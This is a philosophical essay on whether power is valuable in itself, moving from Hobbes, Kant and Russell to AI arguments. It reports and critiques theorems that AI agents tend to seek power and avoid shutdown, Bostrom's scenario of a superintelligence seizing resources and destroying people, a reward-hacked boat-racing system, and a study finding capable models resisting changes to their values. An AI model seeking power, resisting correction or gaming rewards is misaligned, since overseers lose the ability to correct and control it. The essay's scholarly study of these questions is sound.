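Hobbes also explains why people who don't value power for its own sake might keep seeking it. SparkNotes' *human nature* quotes a passage from the next chapter in which he says people have a restless desire for "power after power". Some would be content with a moderate amount, but they can't be sure of keeping what they have unless they get more. This applies to a farmer who wants only to be left alone as much as to a conqueror. It also explains how a gain in power can leave everyone worse off. If one farmer builds a wall and hires guards, the neighbours may feel less safe and hire guards too.

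Immanuel Kant begins his 1785 book *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, now usually called the *Groundwork*, by claiming that only a good will is good without qualification. Intelligence, courage and perseverance are desirable in many ways, he says, but they can become extremely bad if the person who uses them has a bad will. He says the same of power, wealth, honour and health.

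Happiness is on Kant's list too. Most people want happiness for its own sake, and even if a murderer's happiness is bad, that does not make everyone else's a mere means. Korsgaard's contrasts allow that power could be similar: it might be good for its own sake only when a good person has it. Kant therefore gives us a reason to deny that power is always good, but not to deny that it can have final value.

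### Russell on science and its rulers

Bertrand Russell's *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924) applies this view to the growth of knowledge. It is a reply to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who had written hopefully about what science would do for human happiness. Russell argues that science lets the people who hold power achieve their purposes more fully, which is a gain if those purposes are good and a loss if they are evil.

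Russell then adds the factual claim that powerful people in his time had mostly evil purposes, so science was doing harm. He thinks people had used the extra output of industry first to raise larger families, then to live more comfortably, and finally to put more effort into war. Their instincts had not adapted to their new circumstances. Wolves need a fierce appetite because food is hard to find, and dogs, which inherit that appetite, overeat when they can. He compares human rivalry to the dog's appetite, but thinks overfighting is much more dangerous than overeating.

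Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second. Haldane, for example, could have agreed that the value of science depends on people's purposes but replied that most people's purposes are decent.

Russell argues that even if science could improve people's purposes by making them kind, we would not use it to do so unless we were already kind. He imagines a secret society of physiologists who kidnap the world's rulers and inject them with a substance that makes them kind. The physiologists would have to take it themselves first, since otherwise they would prefer to earn titles and fortunes by injecting army recruits with ferocity.

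This is probably too gloomy. Smokers often want to stop wanting cigarettes, and a bad-tempered father may want to be gentler with his children. People can use a new power to bring their motives closer to the ones they already think they should have. But this works only if they have some good aims to begin with, as Russell would insist.

### The argument for having more options

Economists have a formal argument that more options are never worse. In 1979 David Kreps published a model of someone who chooses a menu now and a dish from it later, without yet knowing what they will want to eat. The value of a menu A is

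V(A) = Σₛ p(s) × max uₛ(x), taking the maximum over every x in A.

Here s is a taste the person might turn out to have, p(s) is the probability of that taste, and uₛ(x) is how good dish x would be for someone with that taste. To find the value of the menu, we take how good the best dish would be for each taste and average these values, weighting each by the probability of the taste.

Suppose a diner is equally likely to want fish or steak. The dish she wants is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 4. A menu with only fish is worth 7 on average, and so is a menu with only steak, but a menu with both is worth 10. Adding a dish can't reduce the value of a menu, because she can still order anything that was already on it. If we replace dishes with all the outcomes an agent could bring about, it looks as though a gain in power can't make things worse.

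In the model, however, options have no value of their own. If the restaurant adds a dish that the diner would not choose in any mood, the menu's value does not change. Options are valuable only because the diner may use them, and someone who accepts the neutrality claim would agree.

The model also assumes that the diner will pick the best dish when the time comes. Socrates would question this, because a fool with more options can make a worse choice.

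A second assumption is that options do not tempt her. In 2001 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published a model in which they do. Each dish x has a value u(x) and a temptation v(x), and a menu is worth the highest u + v minus the highest v on it. Suppose a salad has a value of 5 and no temptation, while a burger has a value of 2 and a temptation of 2. The salad alone is worth 5. With both on the menu she still chooses the salad, since its u + v is 5 and the burger's is 4, but the burger's temptation lowers the menu's worth by 2, to 3. If the burger's temptation rises to 4, she will eat it, and the menu is worth 2. She would do better at a restaurant that doesn't serve burgers.

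Kreps's formula also counts only the value to the person choosing. If a burglar buys a crowbar, his menu gets better, but the calculation leaves out the losses of the people he robs. Even if he chooses perfectly and feels no temptation, his new option could make the world worse.

More options can be a disadvantage even to the person who has them, if other people react to those options. A robber has more reason to threaten a bank clerk who can open the safe than one who can't. Hobbes makes a similar point about rich men who are not generous: their money exposes them to envy and does not defend them.

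### How good do our choices have to be?

Suppose an agent will bring about either a good outcome worth +3 or a bad one worth −5, counting the effects on everybody. A gain in power changes these values to +20 and −50. The agent chooses the good outcome with probability p.

Before the gain, the expected value is 3p − 5(1 − p), which is 8p − 5. After the gain, it is 20p − 50(1 − p), which is 70p − 50. The gain therefore raises the expected value only if 70p − 50 is greater than 8p − 5, so p must be greater than 45/62, or about 0.73.

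| Chance of the better outcome | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 13 |
| 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | −8 |

An agent who chooses well nine times out of ten should welcome the new power, but for one who chooses well six times out of ten, it turns a very small expected loss into a large one. The agent in the middle row does more good than harm on average both before and after gaining the power, but the net good is smaller afterward. So even if a powerful technology will have good effects on the whole, we still have to compare them with what would have happened without it.

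The threshold is this high because the bad outcome grew tenfold while the good one grew less than sevenfold. If both had grown tenfold, the gain would have helped whenever p was above 0.625, which is exactly when the agent was already doing more good than harm. Socrates describes this case in the *Euthydemus*, where strength makes a wise person's life better and a fool's life worse.

The example also shows why good judgement matters more as power grows. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 0.8 to the expected value before the gain in power and 7 after it. The numbers are made up, and real choices rarely have two outcomes with known values. But anyone who says more power will be good overall is assuming something about how often people choose well and how much worse the bad outcomes become.

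### Why almost any goal is a reason to seek power

Hobbes thought that people with quite different desires would all want power. Bostrom makes a similar claim about artificial agents, which he calls instrumental convergence. In a passage quoted in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), he says that some things would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, a system whose only goal is to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2024, *Artificial Intelligence*). Some goals are exceptions, such as the goal of doing nothing.

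Sharadin explains in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that other philosophers used this kind of reasoning before Bostrom. Rawls held that people want certain "primary goods" whatever else they want, and used this to argue for fair principles of justice. On one reading, Kant argued that we should sometimes help others because we will all need help ourselves. Bostrom reaches a much darker conclusion, which is that a superintelligent system whose goal was to calculate the digits of pi would have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove any threat to itself. It might cooperate with people only until it could get more digits by destroying them.

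In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a mathematical version of the idea, which Thorstad restates. They imagine an agent moving between states of the world, with a reward function that assigns a number to each state. Their measure of the agent's power in state s is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for the state the agent is in. V*(s) is the largest total reward it could collect from there. The number γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less in that total. E is an average over many possible reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent will get that reward whatever it does next, and the fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. So power is roughly how well the agent could do on average across many goals it might have.

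Suppose the agent in a hallway must enter one of several rooms and stay there forever. Each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. With one room, the agent's power is 1/2. With two rooms it is 2/3, because the better of two random numbers averages 2/3, and with three rooms it is 3/4. Shutting the agent down is like leaving it with one room. Turner and colleagues prove that if one state offers all the options of another, or copies of them, at least as many ways of reassigning the rewards favour the first state as favour the second. They conclude that agents will tend to avoid being shut down.

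This measure has the same form as Kreps's formula, with reward functions in place of tastes. But Kreps's diner will have one of the tastes in the average, while most of the reward functions in Turner's average may belong to nobody. The average may give as much weight to rewards for poisoning a city as to rewards for curing it. In the hallway example, every set of rewards is as likely as its reverse, in which the best room becomes the worst. With three rooms, the best one averages 3/4 and the worst averages 1/4, and adding more rooms moves the two further apart, so an agent with more power can do both better and worse by any given standard.

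For the same reason, the fact that power helps with nearly every goal doesn't determine which goal we should have. Sharadin imagines a magic button that immediately achieves one of the goals of whoever presses it. Everyone would have a reason to press it, including people with terrible goals, but that wouldn't show whether it would be good for the button to exist.

### What the theorems do not prove

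Thorstad thinks that people have read too much into such theorems. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To argue from the usefulness of power to a catastrophe, one has to show that agents will actually pursue power, and that they will pursue so much that humanity permanently loses control. He thinks the theorems show at most that agents will have some reason to keep their options open.

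Thorstad makes the same complaint about an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, who divide the universe into regions. An agent in their model takes resources from any region it does not care about if it can use them elsewhere, and from a region it cares about a little if the gain elsewhere is large enough. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since he cares very little about coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. He adds that if the designers give great weight to the region where people live, the agent will bring resources into it. The model therefore illustrates the neutrality claim, because the same abilities strip the region or enrich it depending on what the agent values.

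The theorem about shutdown relies on counting states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it can do only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A sophisticated agent might notice that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, but then we can predict little about its behaviour from the number of states. If the agent would go to Dreamland, then providing one would be an easy way to make it safe.

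Thorstad also objects that most ways of reassigning moral value would favour mugging, insulting or murdering an old lady over helping her, but this doesn't make a reasonably decent person likely to mug her. An agent's likely behaviour depends on the goals it actually has, and designers will have some influence over those.

I think these objections succeed against the claim that mathematics alone proves AI will seize power, but they do much less to show that it won't. Designers do not always give systems the goals they intend. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was supposed to win a boat race but was rewarded for scoring points, so it learned to steer in circles collecting them. Thorstad complains that the models treat an agent as clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to respond to moral reasons. If the orthogonality thesis is true, however, an agent could understand those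 reasons and still not care about them.

Sharadin argues, on different grounds, that two leading accounts of what it means for an action to promote a goal fail to support Bostrom's conclusion about extreme amounts of resources. But even if Bostrom is right, he has shown only that power is useful to agents with dangerous goals as well as good ones, which does not support the view that power is good in itself.

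### Do some technologies favour some uses?

Some technologies suit good uses better than bad ones, and others the reverse. A vaccine is hard to use as a weapon, and nerve gas has very few peaceful uses. The man in the *Gorgias* could kill anyone in the market with his dagger, but he couldn't have used it to cure anyone. People often say that technology is neutral because anyone can use it for good or ill, which is misleading if it means that every technology suits both equally.

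Russell also saw that some inventions make it easier for a few people at the centre to control everyone else, whatever the inventors wanted. Before the telegraph, ambassadors made many decisions themselves because they could not wait for orders from home. Railways let governments send troops quickly to any province that disobeyed, and modern printing made one large newspaper much cheaper to produce than many small ones.

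This objection doesn't refute the neutrality claim, which is about where the value of a power comes from. We can predict that people will mostly use nerve gas to kill, and condemn its development for that reason, without thinking that the ability to make it is bad in itself. In the numerical example, a technology can change p as well as the stakes. But the objection does show that an inventor can't avoid responsibility with the common excuse that the users will decide, when it is easy to foresee what most of them will decide.

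### Does power change the people who have it?

The numerical example treats p as fixed, which amounts to assuming that power doesn't change a person's character. But Kant says in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* that power and wealth give people confidence, and often too much of it, unless a good will corrects their influence on the mind.

A fairly small change of this kind could reverse the result. Suppose someone chooses well nine times out of ten, but gaining power makes them overconfident and they then choose well only seven times out of ten. The expected value falls from 2.2 to −1, although it would have risen to 13 if their judgement had stayed the same. So we can't safely give someone more power merely because they have used a little of it well.

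Power could also change its holder for the better. Russell thought that a world government established by force would be cruel at first, but that its rulers would become less tyrannical once they felt secure. Which effect is more common is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on whether anyone can remove the ruler. In either case, power matters because it affects its holder's later choices, so this is still a claim about its instrumental value. But "use" has to include more than the deliberate use of a tool, because a tyrant may become arrogant without choosing to.

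### Is understanding more than a means?

The last objection is that some parts of power are good for their own sake. Understanding is the best candidate. It helps us do almost everything, but many people would want to know how the universe began even if they could do nothing with the answer.

Plato's exception for wisdom does not settle this. In the *Euthydemus*, wisdom is good because it leads people to use other things rightly and so makes them happy. Wisdom could therefore still be a means, though one that never goes wrong. It is also much narrower than what we usually call intelligence or knowledge, since Plato thinks a clever person without wisdom can use their cleverness to ruin their life.

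Still, understanding very plausibly has some final value, but its value does not seem to be the value of power. Two doctors may have exactly the same power to heal, even though one understands how the drugs work and the other follows an excellent manual. The first has something that the second lacks. And an astronomer who learns how a distant star formed may understand much more than before while being able to change almost nothing.

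One objection is that understanding is itself an ability, such as the ability to explain and predict. If so, the claim that power is neutral is too strong, because one kind of power is valuable in itself. But we would value that ability because it is understanding, and that gives us no reason to value the ability to make nerve gas, or to think a world is better whenever the people in it can do more.

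## Whether greater intelligence and success in competition lead to better aims

Someone who thinks power is only a means could still welcome almost any increase in it if gaining power improved people's aims. For the earlier agent, who chooses well six times out of ten, the gain in power lowers the expected value from −0.2 to −8. If the agent also learned from gaining power to choose well nine times out of ten, the expected value would instead rise to 13.

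There are two common reasons to expect aims to improve. Powerful beings tend to be intelligent, and a more intelligent being may see more clearly what is worth wanting. Competition may also improve aims, if beings with bad aims keep losing to beings with better ones.

### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) argues against the first reason. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as the perpendicular axes of a graph, with possible minds at nearly every point. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and matching means to ends. An extremely intelligent machine could therefore want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

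Bostrom thinks that having only met minds like our own leads us to expect such a clever machine to notice how silly its goal is. He borrows an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky about old science fiction magazines, whose covers showed giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists seem to have assumed that any creature would find the women attractive. We may be making the same mistake if we assume that any clever machine would see that counting sand is silly.

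The main argument for the thesis is that a method for finding effective plans works whatever the goal. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor, formerly of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, quotes Yudkowsky's illustration. If an alien credibly offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people could work out how to make a lot of paperclips without special difficulty. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could follow the same reasoning without the payment.

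Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But these exceptions rule out only a few combinations of intelligence and goals, and none that pair great intelligence with harmful goals.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are likely. According to *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which would be a much stronger claim. Knowing that a judge can be corrupt doesn't tell us how many judges take bribes. Stuart Armstrong's paper, summarised in *Arguing Orthogonality, published form*, gets a little closer to the question of which minds are likely. He argues that if people can build machines as intelligent as themselves, they can build them with an extremely broad range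 of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they could build. This still doesn't show which of those machines people will build.

Bostrom gives one reason to doubt that an agent's bad goal would improve as the agent got smarter. If a machine that wants to count the sand on Boracay stops wanting to, less sand will get counted, which is a loss by its present standards. It therefore has a reason to protect its goal from change, and greater intelligence should make it better at doing so. Bostrom mentions exceptions, such as an agent that already wants to become more compassionate. People often seem happy to let their own values drift, and he suggests this may be because they don't know precisely what their values are.

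### Would a better reasoner find moral truth?

Moral realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone wants. A realist might argue that a better reasoner discovers more truths, that some of these are moral truths, and that anyone who fully understands that an act is wrong will be moved not to do it. If so, a sufficiently intelligent machine would give up counting sand as soon as it understood that something else mattered more.

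David Hume would have rejected the last step, because he thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Hume's view supports Bostrom's argument, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs can move people by themselves, a strong enough desire might override them, or a mind might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Such a mind might even be so alien that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

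Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in a richer sense. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares in the ordinary way about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, and perhaps it is, but the man could still be brilliant at planning. Bostrom says a machine could likewise plan superbly but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts.

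*The Domain of Orthogonality* replies that moral truths would rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph if they motivate those who understand them. This is plausible if moral facts are much like mathematical ones. It would be strange for a mind to surpass us at physics, history and psychology yet miss every truth about what matters. It would need to know a great deal about what human beings consider right and wrong to predict them at all.

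But knowing what people consider wrong is different from caring about it. A psychopath might write an excellent exam paper on ethics. The realist can say that the psychopath doesn't fully understand what he has written, since otherwise he would behave better. However, if full understanding includes being motivated to act well, it requires more than intelligence, and the realist no longer has a reason to expect it of every intelligent machine. If understanding doesn't require that motivation, the psychopath may understand ethics perfectly well. Either way, the realist still needs an argument that skill at reasoning produces the motivation to act well.

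Some arguments try to connect intelligence with better aims without relying on independent moral facts. One is Korsgaard's argument that anyone who sets ends must respect humanity. As Sharadin describes it, the argument starts from the claim that every rational agent has a reason to value its own capacity to set goals. This is fairly easy to accept, because an agent that can't set or pursue goals won't achieve any. It is harder to show that valuing my own capacity gives me a reason to respect yours, since a machine could value its own agency and still regard everyone else's as an obstacle.

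### Land's case for intelligence as an end

The British philosopher Nick Land also rejects the orthogonality thesis, but he doesn't expect intelligent machines to be kind. Taylor's *Book review* (2024) of *Xenosystems*, a collection of Land's blog posts, sympathetically explains his reasoning. Surviving, gathering resources and becoming smarter are useful for almost any purpose. Bostrom thinks intelligent agents would seek these for the sake of something else, but Land thinks they "exhaust the domain of real purposes" because, he argues, final values have only ever arisen in nature when an instrumental value grew out of proportion.

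He may be right about the history, but it doesn't support his argument much. People may have first loved music because it attracted mates or held groups together, but they now love it for itself, and some of them go hungry to pursue it. If means keep turning into ends in this way, there could be a great many different ends, which is roughly what Bostrom says.

Land also argues that real intelligence has to work on itself. A superintelligence would examine its values as well as its plans, so it wouldn't keep making paperclips just because it was designed to. He cites human beings, who care about more than spreading their genes even though evolution shaped them. Taylor notes that Yudkowsky uses the same example to show how hard it is to give a mind the goals one intends. The example does show that minds can develop goals we wouldn't expect from their origins. But most people came to want things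 like family, friends and leisure, rather than to live for intelligence.

Land's best argument adapts a familiar thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee that he would then kill them. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land asks whether there is anything we trust more than intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing. He thinks anyone who refuses this pill is choosing to remain stupid, and he calls the willingness to take it the will-to-think. Taylor says she would take it.

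Gandhi could instead look for a slower way of getting smarter, or first spend a few years thinking about what would count as corrupting his values. He might trust careful thought and still distrust the pill. If a good argument changes his mind, he can tell us what the argument was. If the pill simply gives him new values, he will approve of them, but that doesn't show they are better, since anyone who takes a drug that makes them love counting grass will approve of their new values too.

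### Winning and being good

When Land asks "Who's going to win?" of those who choose to think and those who don't, he is asking for a prediction. In another post he calls even a confused struggle towards more intelligence "immanently 'good'", which sounds like a claim about value, though he explains that he means only that the struggle is self-improving. He connects prediction with value by saying that whatever we want leads through Pythia, his name for an oracle-like superintelligence, and that Pythia is therefore what we really want. But something we need for everything we want may still be only a means, as the bus is for a woman who needs it to get to the hospital, the cinema and her mother's house.

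The prediction might be right even if this inference is wrong. The inference's main problem is that a mind can try to become more intelligent without valuing intelligence for its own sake. A machine that wanted paperclips would also make itself smarter, as long as that helped it get more of them. It might even beat a machine that valued thinking above everything, because it would stop thinking and build something when that was more useful. Taylor similarly argues that people with the will-to-think have an advantage in thought but may be less ready to fight. She doubts that anyone could easily build a machine that kept one fixed goal, because a part of the machine with other goals might take it over. But if such a machine already existed, she can't see what would defeat it.

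Suppose Land's prediction is correct anyway. In *When "yang" goes wrong* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether an admirer of strength would still admire it regardless of whom the strong put in prison camps. He also imagines that the winner is something like self-copying grey goo, which would be unimpressive even though it had won. And he says that anyone who just wants to be on the winning side should back empty space, since physics suggests that entropy will eventually defeat everyone. Carlsmith adds that few of the people who want to speed up AI would go as far as Land. Many of them expect fast growth to be good for conscious beings, which is an ordinary, testable prediction about consequences.

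### Taylor's middle position

Taylor thinks that Bostrom and Land are both wrong about how intelligence and goals are connected. She distinguishes these views:

- Weak orthogonality: agents of any intelligence, however great, can exist with any kind of goal.
- Strong orthogonality: making an intelligent agent pursue a particular goal involves no extra difficulty beyond the difficulty of computing that goal.
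- Diagonality: as intelligence increases, final goals tend to converge on a single point.

Her own view, obliqueness, is that strong orthogonality and diagonality are both false. Greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values, but it doesn't lead every agent to the same ones.

One of her arguments is about consistency. Suppose that someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. They will pay a penny to swap their coffee for tea, another to swap the tea for juice, and a third to get their coffee back. Intelligent agents tend to get rid of preferences that let others exploit them like this, but simple agents can't, because perfect consistency takes far too much computing. So intelligent agents have different preferences from simple ones. This is a good argument against the complete independence of intelligence and aims, but it only concerns how preferences fit together,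 and even a torturer's preferences can be perfectly consistent.

Taylor has a better argument about concepts. We express our aims in terms of what we think exists, and learning can change that. A woman whose main aim in life is to please the god of a river might come to believe that there is no such god. She might then decide to protect the river, look after the other worshippers, or take up something else entirely, and her old aim doesn't determine which. Taylor knows of no satisfactory method for translating old values into new concepts. Even a paperclip is a natural thing to care about only at a roughly human level of understanding. A mind that described the world in terms of some future physics would have to decide what still counted as a paperclip.

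Taylor also observes that people's values change when they notice that two things they had treated differently are alike. Someone who believes that being the same person means keeping the same atoms may give this up after learning that atoms of one kind are interchangeable. She says that several surprising views of this sort are more popular among people who have thought about them for longer. This may be because thinking leads people to these views, or because people who find them appealing keep thinking about them.

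Another of her arguments, which she considers weaker, is that behaviour doesn't reveal where beliefs end and values begin. In standard decision theory an agent picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(w) × U(r(a, w)), taking the sum over every possible state of the world w.

P(w) is how likely the agent thinks w is, r(a, w) is the result of doing a in w, and U is how much the agent values that result. Only the product of P and U affects the choice, so we can lower one and raise the other without changing what the agent does. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 1/2 chance of rain, and values taking an umbrella at +6 if it rains and −3 if it stays dry. Beth thinks there is a 1/4 chance of rain, and values taking one at +12 if it rains and −2 if it stays dry. For both, taking the umbrella is worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, so both take it. Nobody thinks that beliefs are independent of intelligence.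 Taylor argues that if beliefs and values can be traded off against each other like this, values are unlikely to be independent of intelligence either. But someone could reply that values and some beliefs stay fixed while the rest of our beliefs improve.

To show what partial dependence could look like, she uses logical induction, a procedure for giving probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. Programs bet on the statements in a kind of market, and a theorem prover settles the bets. Bets on statements that have no proof or disproof never settle, and different versions of the procedure can give those statements quite different probabilities. But the probabilities still shift as the procedure runs, because they have to fit with its other results. If values behaved the same way, thinking would keep changing them, and two excellent thinkers could still disagree.

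Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees from diagonal, which would put her much closer to Land than to Bostrom, though she admits it is unclear what question this answers. She compares trying to influence the distant future to steering a boat in a current, where people must both steer and account for the current to get where they want to go.

Taylor says that none of this makes superintelligent machines good. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai points out that as long as superintelligences can end up with different values, and we would approve of only some of them, it is as important as ever that they end up with the right ones. He thinks that in practice this puts Taylor closer to Yudkowsky than to Land. To conclude from Taylor's thesis that intelligence improves our aims, we would need to show that the changes in our aims are improvements, and the changed mind's approval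 is not enough to show that.

### The argument from selection

Competition might improve aims even if thinking doesn't, since people who cheat their customers often go out of business. But several writers have argued that competition would eventually make aims worse.

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) imagines minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. Some of them spend part of their time on music, jokes and friendship. Others work constantly and put everything they earn into making more copies, so they soon greatly outnumber the rest. These workers might also replace parts of their own minds with faster standard components, until nobody was conscious. Bostrom suggests that art and humour may have lasted partly because they showed potential mates and allies how capable someone was, and future minds may find more efficient ways to show it.

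The blogger Scott Alexander made the argument famous in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), named after a god to whom people sacrificed their children. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm could earn $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so all of them earn nothing. Then someone invents a filter that costs $300 a month to run. If everyone uses it, each farm earns $700. But an owner who switches off his filter earns $999, while the others drop to $699. The others have the same reason to switch theirs off, so all the farms can end up earning nothing again even if no owner is wicked or stupid.

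Carlsmith gives the general argument that competition rewards power, and power is independent of goodness, so whoever gives up some goodness to get more power is more likely to win. A small advantage is enough to win if it lasts. If two groups start out equal, but one spends a little on beauty and grows by 1% a year while the other spends nothing on it and grows by 2%, the second will be about 138 times as large as the first after 500 years.

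This calculation assumes that goodness always costs something, that each group keeps its values for centuries, and that nobody steps in. Carlsmith says we need to look at how uncompetitive different kinds of goodness are, and how well beings more intelligent than us would coordinate. The fish farmers could sign a contract or ask the government to fine anyone who switched off a filter.

Alexander's own solution is for a single authority, which he calls a Gardener, to rule the universe on behalf of human values. Behaving worse would give no one an advantage if nobody could compete with the Gardener. Alexander accepts that putting someone in charge of everything risks giving that power to someone like Stalin, and Carlsmith thinks Alexander ends up taking this risk. Good aims would then survive because the most powerful agent happened to have them.

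### Can good agents keep up?

There are several reasons to think good agents would do better than this. One is that others can trust them. Bostrom points out that an agent may miss out on good deals if no one believes it will keep its promises. It could solve this by making promise-keeping one of its final goals and letting others inspect its goals. Others might then refuse to work with an agent that would betray them whenever it benefited.

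Trustworthiness is a real advantage, which explains why ordinary honesty is often useful. But the advantage comes from being trustworthy towards those whose help one needs. Two machines that wanted different kinds of paperclips could inspect each other's goals, agree to divide the Earth between them and keep the agreement, without either caring about the people living there. Alexander seems to hope that goodness has some mysterious power, because it has survived so far. Carlsmith wonders where such a power could come from if goodness is just one of many ways to rank outcomes.

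Good agents can also postpone consumption. The groups in the calculation grew at different rates because one spent money on beauty from the start. It could have copied the other group and saved the beauty for later. Taylor thinks that a machine with humane values and one that wanted paperclips would, for a very long time, agree about what to do. Both would collect the Sun's energy faster and send self-copying probes across the galaxy. She thinks they would disagree about luxuries, perhaps after millions of years, when one would build something like a human utopia and the other enormous structures out of paperclips.

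If this is right, having good aims puts an agent at very little disadvantage in the race itself. But Taylor's list of what both machines would do in the meantime includes turning most of the Earth into computing hardware and replacing living things with simulations or tiny machines. Many people would say that a machine that did this to us had already failed to be good, whatever it planned to build later. People who refuse to torture anyone can't postpone that refusal until they have won, as they could postpone a concert, so an agent with limits of this kind will sometimes lose to one without them. And if the competition never ends, an agent will never get to enjoy the things it postponed.

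Carlsmith discussed this problem in a July 2025 lecture in San Francisco, published as *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*. He asked which versions of the problem are the most fundamental, and looked for ways in which good values might be at an inherent disadvantage. Making AI systems do exactly what their owners want would not be enough to solve the problem. Machines would then compete on people's behalf, but people who wanted a beautiful or gentle world might still lose to those who wanted only to expand.

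Carlsmith points out, however, that agents differ in how much they want to rule the universe. An agent gains little from fighting for a second galaxy if it would be almost as happy with one, and an agent that cares only about the next fifty years has no use for power after that. Such agents have good reason to agree on a settlement and punish anyone who breaks it. Whether they could enforce it depends partly on whether planets are easier to defend or to attack, which nobody knows yet.

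### What trained AI systems can tell us

The thinkers in this dispute mostly argue about imaginary minds, but Mantas Mazeika and colleagues studied existing language models in *Utility Engineering* (February 2025). They repeatedly asked the models which of two outcomes they preferred, using hundreds of outcomes, and then tried to give each outcome a score that would predict the answers. More capable models were more coherent, in that they contradicted themselves less often and a single set of scores predicted their answers better. Their preferences were also more similar to one another's.

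More capable models had more coherent preferences, which fits Taylor's argument about consistency quite well, but some of those preferences were ones that hardly anybody would defend. GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued lives in some countries well above lives in others, and more capable models tended to be more opposed to future changes in their values.

The study has clear limits. It made the models choose between two outcomes, which can make a model look as if it has a firm ranking when it has no real preference. A model's stated preferences may also differ from what it does when it can act. Newer models have long since surpassed the ones in the study. And more capable models learn from much the same human writing, so their preferences may be growing more similar because of their training rather than because intelligence changes values.

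Mazeika and colleagues also trained a model to answer as a simulated assembly of citizens would, and its preferences moved towards the assembly's, even on questions outside the training. If developers can change a model's preferences without making it smarter, those preferences depend on more than its intelligence. This is encouraging if the developers have good aims, but the same method would presumably work for developers with bad ones.

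No experiment on language models could refute the orthogonality thesis, which is only that certain minds are possible. Finding a very clever model with excellent aims wouldn't rule those minds out. If a clever model had dreadful aims, a moral realist could still say that it doesn't yet reason well enough. Experiments can show how aims and abilities go together in systems that people have built by particular methods, but they reveal much less about an ideal reasoner or about systems built in other ways. Developers still have to decide what to do with the systems they have, which may have bad aims even if a perfect reasoner would be good.

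## What history shows about rising human power and welfare

People have been gaining power for far longer than they have been training AI systems, so history offers much more evidence about what power does to lives and aims. That evidence bears differently on each claim. If the identity claim is true, the growth of human power since the Stone Age is already an improvement, and would be even if everyone had become miserable. Figures on health and happiness can't refute this claim, but they can show what its believers have to accept. If the discovery claim is true, we should find kinds of good that earlier people did not have. If the neutrality claim is true, we should find both gains and harms, and how much good an ability does should depend on who has it.

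Even if the growth of power had brought nothing but gains, power could still be neutral in itself, since people might have used it well every time. So history is most useful for testing two factual premises: that new goods have outweighed new evils, and that people who gain power come to have better aims.

### Longer lives and new goods

Mortality among children under five has fallen by 60% since 1990, according to UNICEF's *2025 Child Mortality Report Key facts* (2026). Equitable Growth's *Review of Ben Friedman's "The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth"* reports that life expectancy at birth has risen from the twenties before industrialisation to the seventies today. The old figure is so low largely because so many children died. According to the World Bank's *Extreme Poverty*, around 60% of people lived in extreme poverty in 1950, though the early figures are very uncertain. The UN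 Statistics Division's *No poverty* puts the 2026 share at about 10%, or 826 million people living on less than $3.00 a day. Two centuries ago most adults could not read, and now roughly seven in eight can.

People could not have made these enormous gains without new abilities, but they needed particular ones. O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, argues that life expectancy rose as knowledge of health and sanitation spread, independently of national income. Having the ability is not enough, either. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026) says that cheap, proven methods could have saved most of the 4.9 million children who died before the age of five in 2024. Since 2015 the fall in child mortality has slowed by more than 60%, even though medicine has kept advancing.

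Health and literacy are old goods that more people now have, so their spread doesn't show that growing power helps people discover new goods. Recorded music is a fairly clear example of such a discovery. Before Edison's phonograph of 1877, people could hear music only while somebody nearby was playing it. Recording first gave them more of a good they already knew. Later, musicians used tape to make pieces that no group of players could have performed in a room, and listeners learned to judge a recording as a work in its own right.

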